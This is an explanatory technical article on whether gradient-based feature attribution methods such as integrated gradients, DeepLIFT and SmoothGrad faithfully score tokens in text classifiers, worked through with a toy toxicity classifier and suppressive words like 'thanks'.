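# Faithfulness of gradient-based feature attribution for text classifiers

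## What would it mean for a token's score to be faithful?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score, which should measure how much that part contributed to the output. For a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as spam and not spam, the parts are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the model's output changes as its input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every token, so the simplest of these methods need little computation. Whether the scores are accurate depends on the model and on what one takes "contributed" to mean.

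Developers use these scores to debug models and catch shortcuts. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that a question classifier took the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Companies can also use the scores to justify decisions. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed picking those reasons by attribution score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines that procedure.

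### From words to a logit

A neural network does arithmetic, so the text has to become numbers first. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table then swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that training has adjusted. The layers of the network combine the embeddings and end in a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. With only two classes a single logit $z$ is enough, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

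$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If 0.5 is also the cut-off, the sign of the logit settles the verdict.

Toxicity detection is a common use of such classifiers. The Perspective API, a widely used one, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each comment. A score of 0.7, as *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains, means that seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic, which is to say rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Here is a toy version that one can check by hand:

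$$\text{logit} = -1.0 + 2.4\,[\text{idiot}] + 0.6\,[\text{you}] - 0.9\,[\text{please}] - 1.5\,[\text{thanks}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the comment contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Other words have no effect. For the comment "you idiot, please go, thanks", the logit is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40, so the classifier labels the comment harmless. Deleting "thanks" raises the logit to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75, which changes the label to toxic.

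In this toy, the derivative of the logit with respect to [thanks] is −1.5, which matches the word's effect on the logit exactly because the toy is linear. In a real network, each derivative is taken with respect to one coordinate of a token's embedding, and it gives the rate at which the logit changes when that coordinate changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A token has hundreds of coordinates and needs one score, so the usual practice is to add up the scores of its coordinates, as *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) describes. But the derivative describes infinitesimal changes, and words are discrete, so no word is an infinitesimal step away from "thanks". Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, blame much of the gradient's bad reputation in language tasks on this mismatch and defend its use on continuous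 data.

The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. In the toy example, "thanks" always lowers the logit by 1.5. It lowers the probability by 0.35 on the comment above but by only 0.26 on "you idiot, thanks", because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Sundararajan and colleagues state their definition for outputs between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit. The logit is better for measuring what a word does, since the word's effect on it doesn't shrink merely because the classifier was already confident.

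### Words that push the score down

"Please" and "thanks" are suppressive features because their presence lowers the score of the output being explained. Their attributions are negative relative to that output. If we were explaining why the classifier labelled the comment harmless, the same two words would count as evidence for that label and "idiot" as evidence against it.

Nobody has to program such weights in. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) ranks tokens by how strongly they mark polite text in a politeness dataset, and "Thanks" comes first, "please" fourth. A toxicity classifier that trains on data where polite comments are mostly harmless ones could easily pick up negative weights for both. (The same ranking is a warning against tidy stories. Lower-case "you" is fifth among the polite tokens, while capitalised "You" is ninth among the impolite ones.)

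The suppressive words matter to an auditor because they decided this case. Someone who reads only the positive scores will learn that the classifier reacts to "idiot" and "you", but not why it judged the message harmless. The suppressive words also create a loophole, since a sender who knows the weights can add a polite sign-off to any insult and lower its score by 1.5 units.

### Faithful and convincing are different things

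Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people tend to want together in an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend and relies on the accompanying explanation because it sounds right, even though it misdescribes the model.

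The toy classifier shows how easily a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. A moderator who reads "you idiot, please go, thanks" will focus on "idiot", and a heat-map (the text with each word coloured by its score) that highlights only that word will look sensible to her. But the heat-map can't explain the classifier's verdict, because the classifier labelled the comment harmless and "idiot" counted against that label.

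Asking people whether an explanation looks good does not test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For a similar reason, they rule out comparing explanations with human-provided correct answers, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlighted token was chosen at random. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) repeats the warning for classifiers of legal texts.

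Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and we can't judge whether a token's score is accurate until we know how to interpret it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that one can read the same attribution as a prediction of what happens when each feature is changed, as a ranking of the features, or just as a way of picking the top few. A score that is supposed to be a feature's contribution is a prediction, and to check it we have to specify what the feature's absence looks like and how to count its contribution.

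### Absent, compared with what?

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of the features' contributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of those features. They motivate this definition by how people ordinarily assign blame. When we say that ice caused a fall, we are comparing the icy pavement with one without ice. In the toy example, the obvious baseline is a comment with none of the four words, whose logit is −1.0.

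Real text classifiers have no obvious baseline. One can delete the token, replace it with a special mask token, or replace its embedding with zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input to a text network. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. This is a reasonable heuristic, but an auditor can't assume that a particular network follows this tendency.

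The choice of baseline changes the scores, because a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average height and weight, whose height and weight get no credit against a baseline of averages. Similarly, if a forum's users nearly always sign off with "thanks", an auditor might use a comment containing only "thanks" as the baseline. The word's score would then drop from −1.5 to 0, and the explanation would no longer show that "thanks" let the insult through.

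When features interact, changing the baseline value of one feature can also change the scores of the others. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where its value is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed, and an even split gives each a score of one half. Against (1, 0), only the second feature has changed, so it gets the whole 1. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the model's output relative to different baselines.

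### Two exact answers

Fix the baseline $x'$, and write $x_S$ for the input in which the features in the set $S$ keep their real values and the rest take their baseline values. $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The simplest way to measure a feature's contribution is to take it away and look. This is the ablation effect:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})$$

For "thanks" it is −0.4 − 1.1 = −1.5.

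The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share a joint payoff among players, looks at more than the last step. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The average over all orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr]$$

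where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The ablation effect is the one term in this sum where $i$ arrives last.

Shapley values satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the whole difference between the output and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the toy example, the difference is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6, and the scores also sum to 0.6 (2.4 + 0.6 − 0.9 − 1.5). Completeness is useful only for checking that the scores add up to the right total. An attribution that gave the full 0.6 to the word "go", which the classifier ignores, and zero to everything else would also satisfy completeness.

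For the toy, ablation effects and Shapley values coincide, because each word adds its weight regardless of company. They stop coinciding as soon as words interact. Keep "idiot" and "you" as they are, and change only how the classifier discounts politeness, in such a way that the comment's logit stays at −0.4:

| How politeness lowers the logit | Ablation effect of "please" / "thanks" | Shapley value of "please" / "thanks" |
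|---|---|---|
| −0.9 for "please", −1.5 for "thanks" | −0.9 / −1.5 | −0.9 / −1.5 |
| −2.4 once, if either word occurs | 0 / 0 | −1.2 / −1.2 |
| −2.4 only if both words occur | −2.4 / −2.4 | −1.2 / −1.2 |

In the middle row, deleting either polite word alone has no effect, though together the two words are why the insult passed. In the bottom row, the effects of deleting each word separately add up to 4.8 units of suppression, twice the actual total of 2.4. The Shapley values add up correctly in both rows, but they are identical, so they don't show that a single deletion flips the verdict in the bottom row but not in the middle one.

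Whether the ablation effect or the Shapley value is more helpful depends on the use. Shanklin and colleagues give a credit example in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The two interacting factors each get a Shapley value of 2, the lowest of the four, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The ablation effect is therefore more helpful to an applicant looking for an error in her file, while the Shapley value is more helpful for dividing responsibility without counting the same 4 points twice.

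Even "the Shapley value" can refer to several quantities. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten input variables. One popular version of the Shapley value treats an absent feature as unknown and averages the model's output over patients with the same values for the remaining features. It gave the seven ignored variables non-zero scores because its scores also reflect correlations in the data. The version with a fixed baseline, used in the formula above, gave them zero. The fixed baseline is the right version for measuring what the model does with its input.

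An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the classifier's output for every subset of features. A comment of twenty tokens requires about a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly that length. This is why approximating the result from derivatives is appealing.

### How close is close enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies the model, so somewhere it will misdescribe it, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, which may differ between models, tasks and even individual inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a definition one can apply: scores are faithful, for a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, if they predict the effects of those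 interventions to within the tolerance. (The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, a condition that an ordinary classifier with a word missing may not meet.)

Requiring a score's size to fall within a tolerance is stricter than requiring only the correct sign. Potyka and colleagues call correctness of sign qualitative faithfulness and correctness of magnitude quantitative faithfulness. Suppose a method gives "thanks" a score of −0.3 in the toy classifier. The sign is right, so an auditor will correctly call the word suppressive. But if she reads the score as an ablation effect, she will also expect deleting the word to move the logit from −0.4 to −0.1, leaving the comment harmless, when deleting it actually moves the logit to 1.1.

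## How do gradient methods turn derivatives into token scores?

Gradient methods differ in the point at which they take the derivatives of the output and in what they multiply them by. One example is enough to follow them all: the version of the toy classifier in which politeness lowers the logit by 2.4 once, if the comment contains either "please" or "thanks". A network can do this with a single ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

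$$f = -3.4 + 2.4\,[\text{idiot}] + 0.6\,[\text{you}] + 2.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-[\text{please}]-[\text{thanks}])$$

For "you idiot, please go, thanks", the ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0, so the logit is −0.4. For a baseline with none of the four words, it receives 1 and outputs 1, so the logit is −1.0. The Shapley values of the two polite words are −1.2 each. We let each bracket take any value between 0 and 1 so that we can differentiate the logit with respect to it.

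### The gradient, alone and times the input

The oldest score is the size of the derivative, usually known as saliency:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives this form for image classifiers, where it began. Because of the absolute value, a word that raises the logit and a word that lowers it can get the same score. For that reason, *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) left saliency out of its comparison.

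Even with its sign, a derivative isn't a contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, one of which returns 1.05 dollars per dollar and the other 10. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the derivatives are 1.05 and 10, but the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000. The derivatives tell the investor where to put the next dollar. To find out where the existing capital came from, she has to multiply each derivative by the amount invested, which is gradient × input:

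$$\text{score}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the toy classifier, this correctly gives "idiot" a score of 2.4 and "you" a score of 0.6. It gives "please" and "thanks" 0, even though they let the insult through, because the ReLU is flat at −1 and a small change in either bracket has no effect.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad takes the derivative at many points near the input and averages:

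$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that the derivatives of an image classifier fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Averaging the derivatives over noisy copies of the input should therefore be more informative than using the value at one point. They recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of the input values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

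However, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent by visually inspecting 200 images, which tests plausibility. They concede that the speckles in an unsmoothed map could be faithful, because the network may really rely on scattered pixels.

The averaging also doesn't help when the flat region is wide. With 20% noise on both polite words, the toy model's ReLU switches on in about one copy in 5,000, so the average derivative stays close to 0.

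For text, one can add the noise to the embeddings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, smooth over similar texts instead. They find the texts whose hidden representations lie closest to the input's, compute gradients for those too, and raise a token's score if similar tokens have large gradients there. They argue that this does not violate faithfulness because the model was trained on the same texts. This argument is weak because a word's importance in neighbouring texts does not establish its effect in this one. Their motivating example is a computer description in which the plain gradient "misses" the memory size, but that would be correct if the classifier did not use the memory size.

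### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with flat regions by taking derivatives all the way from the baseline to the input. The straight line between them consists of the points $x'+\alpha(x-x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy classifier, all four brackets grow from 0 to 1 together. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1, crossing 0 halfway. The derivative for "thanks" is −2.4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is −1.2. Multiplying that by the difference from the baseline, which is 1, gives a score of −1.2. "Please" gets the same score. Here the scores match the Shapley values; the next section explains when that happens.

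A computer replaces the integral with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 50 steps, the ReLU is on at 24 of the points (at the 25th its input is exactly 0, where software usually sets the slope to 0). Each polite word then scores −1.152 instead of −1.2. This error can be detected without knowing the true scores, because exact IG scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the change in the logit. The four scores here add up to 0.696, but the logit rose by 0.6.

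Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check, and using more steps if the sum is off. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to get within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. When a text contains suppressive words, the sum can be off by a much larger percentage than the individual scores. In the toy example, the gap of 0.096 is 16% of the rise of 0.6, but each polite word's score is only 4% wrong. This happens because the rise is what remains after large positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Meeting a percentage threshold will therefore take many more steps for such a comment than for a plain insult.

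Passing the check doesn't show that the scores are faithful either. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) explained film-review verdicts by the language model BERT and reduced the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055 by increasing the number of steps from 50 to 250. However, the scores barely improved on tests that mask the highest-scored words and measure the change in the prediction. The remaining disagreement between the scores and the model evidently has causes other than a coarse sum.

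Integrated gradients (IG) uses a straight line from baseline to input, but any smooth path between them gives scores that satisfy completeness, and different paths can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight path treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four sets of axioms that single out IG within a class of methods. The mathematical case for the straight line is respectable, but it doesn't cover whether the points on the line resemble the classifier's training data.

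### DeepLIFT and LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different at first. It takes the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer. Suppose a neuron received $z=\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, output $h(z)$, and has an amount of relevance $r$ to pass back. The version called ε-LRP splits $r$ in proportion to what each input added to $z$:

$$r_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{z+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z)}\;r$$

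If an input feeds several neurons, its score is the sum of what it receives from each. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when $z$ is near 0.

At the output neuron, $r$ is the output $h(z)$ itself. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the first step therefore assigns input $i$ a score of $x_i w_i \cdot h(z)/z$, whereas gradient × input assigns it $x_i w_i \cdot h'(z)$. The only difference is that the ratio $h(z)/z$ replaces the nonlinearity's slope $h'(z)$. Ancona and colleagues prove, working backwards one layer at a time, that this is also the only difference across the whole network.

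They prove a similar result for DeepLIFT (short for Deep Learning Important FeaTures) with its original "Rescale" rule. DeepLIFT runs the network on the baseline as well as the input and records how much each neuron changed between the two. If $z'$ is what a neuron received on the baseline, the replacement slopes are

$$g_{\text{LRP}}=\frac{h(z)}{z},\qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}}=\frac{h(z)-h(z')}{z-z'}$$

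Everything else is ordinary backpropagation, which multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from the input to the output and adds up the products. If $\partial^g$ denotes a derivative with these replacement slopes, the scores are $x_i\,\partial^g f/\partial x_i$ for ε-LRP and $(x_i-x_i')\,\partial^g f/\partial x_i$ for DeepLIFT. A programmer can implement both in a few lines by overriding the slope of the nonlinearity in standard software.

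In the toy classifier, the LRP ratio is 0/(−1) = 0, so both polite words score 0, as they did with gradient × input. For DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input went from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope is ½ and each polite word scores 2.4 × ½ × (−1) = −1.2. DeepLIFT gets these nonzero scores with a single backward pass, even though the ReLU is in its flat region.

The price is that the scores can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function:

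$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\bigr)$$

At $a=3$, $b=1$, with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives $a$ and $b$ the scores 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The DeepLIFT scores differ even though the two networks produce the same output for every input. A score that is supposed to measure an effect on the output can have only one correct value for a given function, input and baseline, although one could argue that an explanation should also reflect how the network computes that output.

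Ancona and colleagues' reformulation also assumes that the network never multiplies two activations together. Transformers, the architecture of BERT and most current language models, do this in every attention layer, and LRP needs extra rules to handle them.

### From an embedding to one number

The brackets in the toy example could vary continuously from 0 to 1, but a real classifier looks up each token's embedding, and that lookup is not differentiable. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is why gradient methods take derivatives with respect to the embedding's coordinates instead of the token itself. The methods must then combine these derivatives into one score per token, and how they do so determines whether the score keeps its sign.

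Take embeddings with three coordinates and these made-up values, picked so that the dot products reproduce the weights of the original linear toy:

- "idiot": embedding (−0.9, −0.3, 0.6), gradient (−1, −2, 1.5)
- "thanks": embedding (0.6, −0.2, 0.2), gradient (−2, 1, −0.5)

| How to reduce the vector | "idiot" | "thanks" | Sign of the word's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient (root of the summed squares) | 2.69 | 2.29 | lost |
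| Sum of the gradient's absolute values | 4.5 | 3.5 | lost |
| Mean of the gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 | unreliable |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 2.4 | −1.5 | kept |

The L2 norm and the sum of absolute values give "thanks" almost as high a score as "idiot". The mean is more misleading because it can be negative, so it seems to show whether a word raises or lowers the classifier's output. It measures how the output would change if every coordinate of the embedding grew by the same small amount, which has nothing to do with the word's presence. In this example, the mean is −0.5 for both words.

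The dot product multiplies each coordinate's derivative by the coordinate's value and adds the results. For "thanks", this gives −1.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −1.5. This is gradient × input applied to an embedding, with the zero vector as the baseline. Summing the coordinate scores of IG or DeepLIFT also gives a token score and preserves their total. Ancona and colleagues sum scores this way, as do Sanyal and Ren (2021) in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*.

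A signed method can still lose its signs at this last step. Zhang and colleagues square the coordinate scores before adding them, for both gradient × input and IG, which turns the −1.5 for "thanks" into +1.49. Averaging the coordinate scores keeps the sign but divides every score by the number of coordinates, so with 768 coordinates, a common size, −1.5 becomes −0.002. Enguehard divides all the scores in a sentence by their overall norm, which keeps the signs and proportions, but the numbers are no longer in logits and one can't compare them between comments.

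### What to put in place of a word

IG and DeepLIFT need a baseline embedding for each token, traditionally the zero vector. To explain their translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. These markers are the same in the input and the baseline, so they get a score of zero, which is sensible because they aren't part of the original text.

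Sanyal and Ren use the padding token as the baseline. This token fills up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Enguehard objects that its embedding isn't trained to mean anything, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. If the padding embedding in the three-coordinate example were (0.8, −0.1, 0.2), the difference between "thanks" and padding would be (−0.2, −0.1, 0), and its dot product with the gradient would be +0.3. "Thanks" would then count as evidence of toxicity. This score is correct relative to padding, which would lower the logit by 1.8 in that position, while "thanks" lowers it by only 1.5. But an auditor who takes the baseline to mean "no word here" would wrongly conclude that "thanks" raises the logit.

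Enguehard prefers the mask token as the baseline. BERT and similar models are trained to fill in masked words, so the mask's embedding comes to stand for an unspecified word. GPT-2 has no mask token, so he uses padding there. In his experiments, IG does much better with the mask than with padding. However, his tests also measure success by masking words, which may favour scores computed against a mask. A classifier that never saw a mask during fine-tuning may also react to one oddly. This risk is greater for the unknown-word token, which some tokenizers keep for text they can't represent, if it rarely appeared in training.

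The baseline can also be an average embedding. Sarpong and Commey list the mean of the data and samples from the training data among the common references for attribution in general. The average of all word embeddings isn't the embedding of any word, and weighting it by frequency makes it largely a mix of very common tokens, such as commas and "the". Using sampled real texts as baselines and averaging the scores avoids artificial embeddings at the endpoint. Each score then compares the word with what people typically write in its place, rather than with the absence of a word.

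For an audit of suppressive words, the mask token looks like the best default baseline for BERT-like models, as long as the classifier's output on the fully masked comment is unremarkable. Running a second baseline takes little extra compute. If a word's score changes sign between the two, the word is suppressive relative to only one of them.

### Paths that stay close to real words

Even with a good baseline, IG averages derivatives taken at points along the path that no real comment could produce. Halfway between the zero vector and "you idiot, please go, thanks", for example, every embedding has half its original length.

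Sanyal and Ren therefore bend the path towards real words. Their discretized integrated gradients (DIG) starts at a word's embedding and works back to the baseline. At each step the algorithm searches the neighbouring words in the vocabulary for an anchor. Some of the anchor's coordinates usually lie outside the range between the current point and the baseline, and the algorithm moves those inside it, so that no coordinate ever doubles back. The adjusted anchor becomes the next point on the path. One version of the search picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment. Numbering the points from baseline to input, the score of a coordinate is

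$$\text{DIG}_i = \sum_{k}\frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\bigl(x_i^{k+1}-x_i^{k}\bigr)$$

With evenly spaced points on a straight line, this is the Riemann sum for IG.

For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the path points on film-review sentences were about a third closer to the nearest real word (an average distance of 0.229 instead of 0.344). Adding anchors, the usual remedy for a bad sum, makes the path longer and raises the completeness error. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the existing points, and three rounds reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9%.

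It is less clear whether closeness to words improves the scores. Sanyal and Ren report that DIG beat IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, judged by masking or removing high-scored words. But the correlation between closeness and success on these tests averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across combinations. Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask token as baseline. Plain IG won all nine combinations on log-odds, which measures how much masking the top words lowers the probability of the predicted class, so the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the shape of the path.

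Enguehard's own concern is the sentence. IG moves all the words at once, so the intermediate points may add up to a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) moves one word at a time. Write $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ for the text with word $i$ masked and everything else in place. Coordinate $j$ of word $i$ then gets

$$\text{SIG}_{ij} = (x_{ij}-\bar{x}^{\,i}_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar{x}^{\,i}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}^{\,i})\bigr)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

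and the word's score is the sum over its coordinates, before the division by the norm. SIG beat IG in most of Enguehard's comparisons.

However, completeness applies to each of these one-word paths separately, as Enguehard notes, so the coordinate scores of word $i$ must add up to the word's ablation effect, $f(x)-f(\bar{x}^{\,i})$. Apart from scaling and Riemann-sum error, SIG's word scores are ablation effects, which one can compute exactly by running the classifier once per word, without derivatives. Enguehard's runs on 2,000 long film reviews took about five days each for BERT and the related model RoBERTa. His results are better evidence that ablation effects do well in masking tests than they are for a new gradient method. SIG also fails where ablation does, giving "please" and "thanks" 0 each in the toy classifier.

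### Putting words back together

Tokenizers often cut a word into pieces, and gradient methods score each piece separately. One of Enguehard's examples is a review that calls a film "junk food cinema at its greasiest". IG puts the piece "gr" among the most important tokens, while SIG picks "ea". Neither piece means anything to a reader, who wants a score for "greasiest".

When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the natural rule is to add their signed scores, which keeps the total attribution unchanged and preserves whether the word supports or suppresses the prediction overall. Suppose "thanks" is split into two pieces with scores of +0.4 and −1.9. Their sum is −1.5. The mean, −0.75, would halve the word's score only because it was split, while using only the piece with the larger magnitude would overstate the suppression at −1.9. Adding absolute values would give 2.3, a large positive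 score for a suppressive word.

The ablation effects of a word's pieces don't always add up to the effect of the whole word. If the classifier recognises a word from either of its pieces, masking one piece at a time will show no effect. Measuring the word's ablation effect requires masking all its pieces together. For the same reason, SIG can miss a word that matters when it is run piece by piece.

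### Costs and software

The table shows the number of backward passes needed for one explanation. We assume that coordinate scores are summed with their signs when the method produces signed scores. $K$ is the number of noisy copies and $m$ is the number of steps.

| Method | Score of a coordinate | Backward passes | Signed? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $\lvert\partial f/\partial x_i\rvert$ | 1 | no | no |
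| Gradient × input | $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ | 1 | yes | not in general |
| SmoothGrad | mean of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ over noisy copies | $K$, often 50 | yes, but a slope and not a contribution | no |
| IG | $(x_i-x_i')\,\times$ mean derivative on the straight line | $m$, often 20–300 | yes | yes, up to step error |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $(x_i-x_i')\,\partial^g f/\partial x_i$ | 1, plus a forward pass on the baseline | yes | yes, if the network multiplies no activations |
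| ε-LRP | $x_i\,\partial^g f/\partial x_i$ | 1 | yes | not in general |
| DIG | sum of derivative × step along a bent path | $m$, 30 in the original tests | yes | yes, up to step error |
| SIG | IG for one word, with the others fixed | $m$ × number of words | yes | only word by word |

Few people need to program these methods themselves, because toolkits already implement them. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares the available ones. Captum is the broadest, with 22 attribution methods. ferret has fewer methods but works with the popular Hugging Face library of language models and includes tests of the explanations. Inseq is for models that generate text. The paper's own toolkit, also called EvalxNLP, wraps saliency, gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT for text classifiers, and adds several methods that don't rely on gradients. It also offers guided backpropagation, which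 highlights positive contributions by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, and is therefore a poor choice for finding suppressive words.

A method's name doesn't fully specify how its scores are computed. Two auditors can both run "integrated gradients" on the same comment and get different scores for "thanks" because one used padding as the reference and the other used a mask, or because one took a norm and the other took a sum. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the reference and the path along with the scores. For text, researchers should also report how they reduced embeddings to token scores and merged word pieces, since either step can remove a minus sign.

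## When do gradient scores equal exact contributions?

Gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG), the ablation effect and the Shapley value look like four different calculations, but they share a form. Each multiplies the feature's difference from the baseline, $d_i=x_i-x_i'$, by an average of the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. They differ only in where they take the derivative:

| Score | Points that enter the average |
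|---|---|
| Gradient × input | the input only |
| Ablation effect | the line on which feature $i$ moves from its baseline value to its real value while the others keep their real values |
| IG | the line on which all features move together |
| Shapley value | every line on which feature $i$ moves alone while each other feature sits at its baseline value or its real value, weighted by how often a random order produces that situation |

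The change in a function along a line equals its average slope times the distance covered. Ancona and colleagues use this to write the ablation effect as an averaged derivative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) does the same for the Shapley value, treating it as an average over paths that run along the edges of a box from the baseline to the input. The four scores therefore agree if the derivative has the same average over each of these sets of points.

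### Linear logits

In a linear classifier the derivative never changes. If

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

then $\partial f/\partial x_i=w_i$ at every point, any average of it is $w_i$, and all four scores equal

$$w_i\,(x_i-x_i').$$

In the original toxicity classifier, with a baseline that contains none of the four words, the ablation effect and Shapley value of "thanks" are both −1.5. Gradient × input gives the same value, −1.5 × 1, and IG does too, because the slope is −1.5 along the whole path.

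The scores still depend on the baseline. Suppose "thanks" has a weight of −1.5 and appears in a fifth of a forum's comments. If an auditor uses the average comment as the baseline, the word's 0/1 feature has a baseline value of 0.2. In a comment that contains the word, its score is −1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.2. In a comment that lacks it, the score is −1.5 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.3. The positive score is correct, because the comment's logit is 0.3 higher than it would be with the feature at its baseline value. But the word's weight is still negative, so an auditor who lists every feature with a positive score as toxic language would wrongly include "thanks" when it is absent from the comment.

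For a linear model, using the average comment as the baseline gives the same scores as using real comments as baselines and averaging the results. Four-fifths of the real baselines lack "thanks" and give it a score of −1.5, and one-fifth contain it and give it 0, so the average is again −1.2. This requires subtracting the baseline from the input before multiplying by the derivative. Software that multiplies the derivative by the raw input returns −1.5 when the comment being explained contains "thanks" and 0 when it doesn't, which are the scores for a zero baseline.

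Potyka and colleagues point out that a linear model behaves the same way over its whole domain, so a single score per feature can have the right sign and size everywhere. This is true if the score is the feature's weight, but the feature's contribution can change sign from one comment to another while the weight stays fixed, as the forum example shows.

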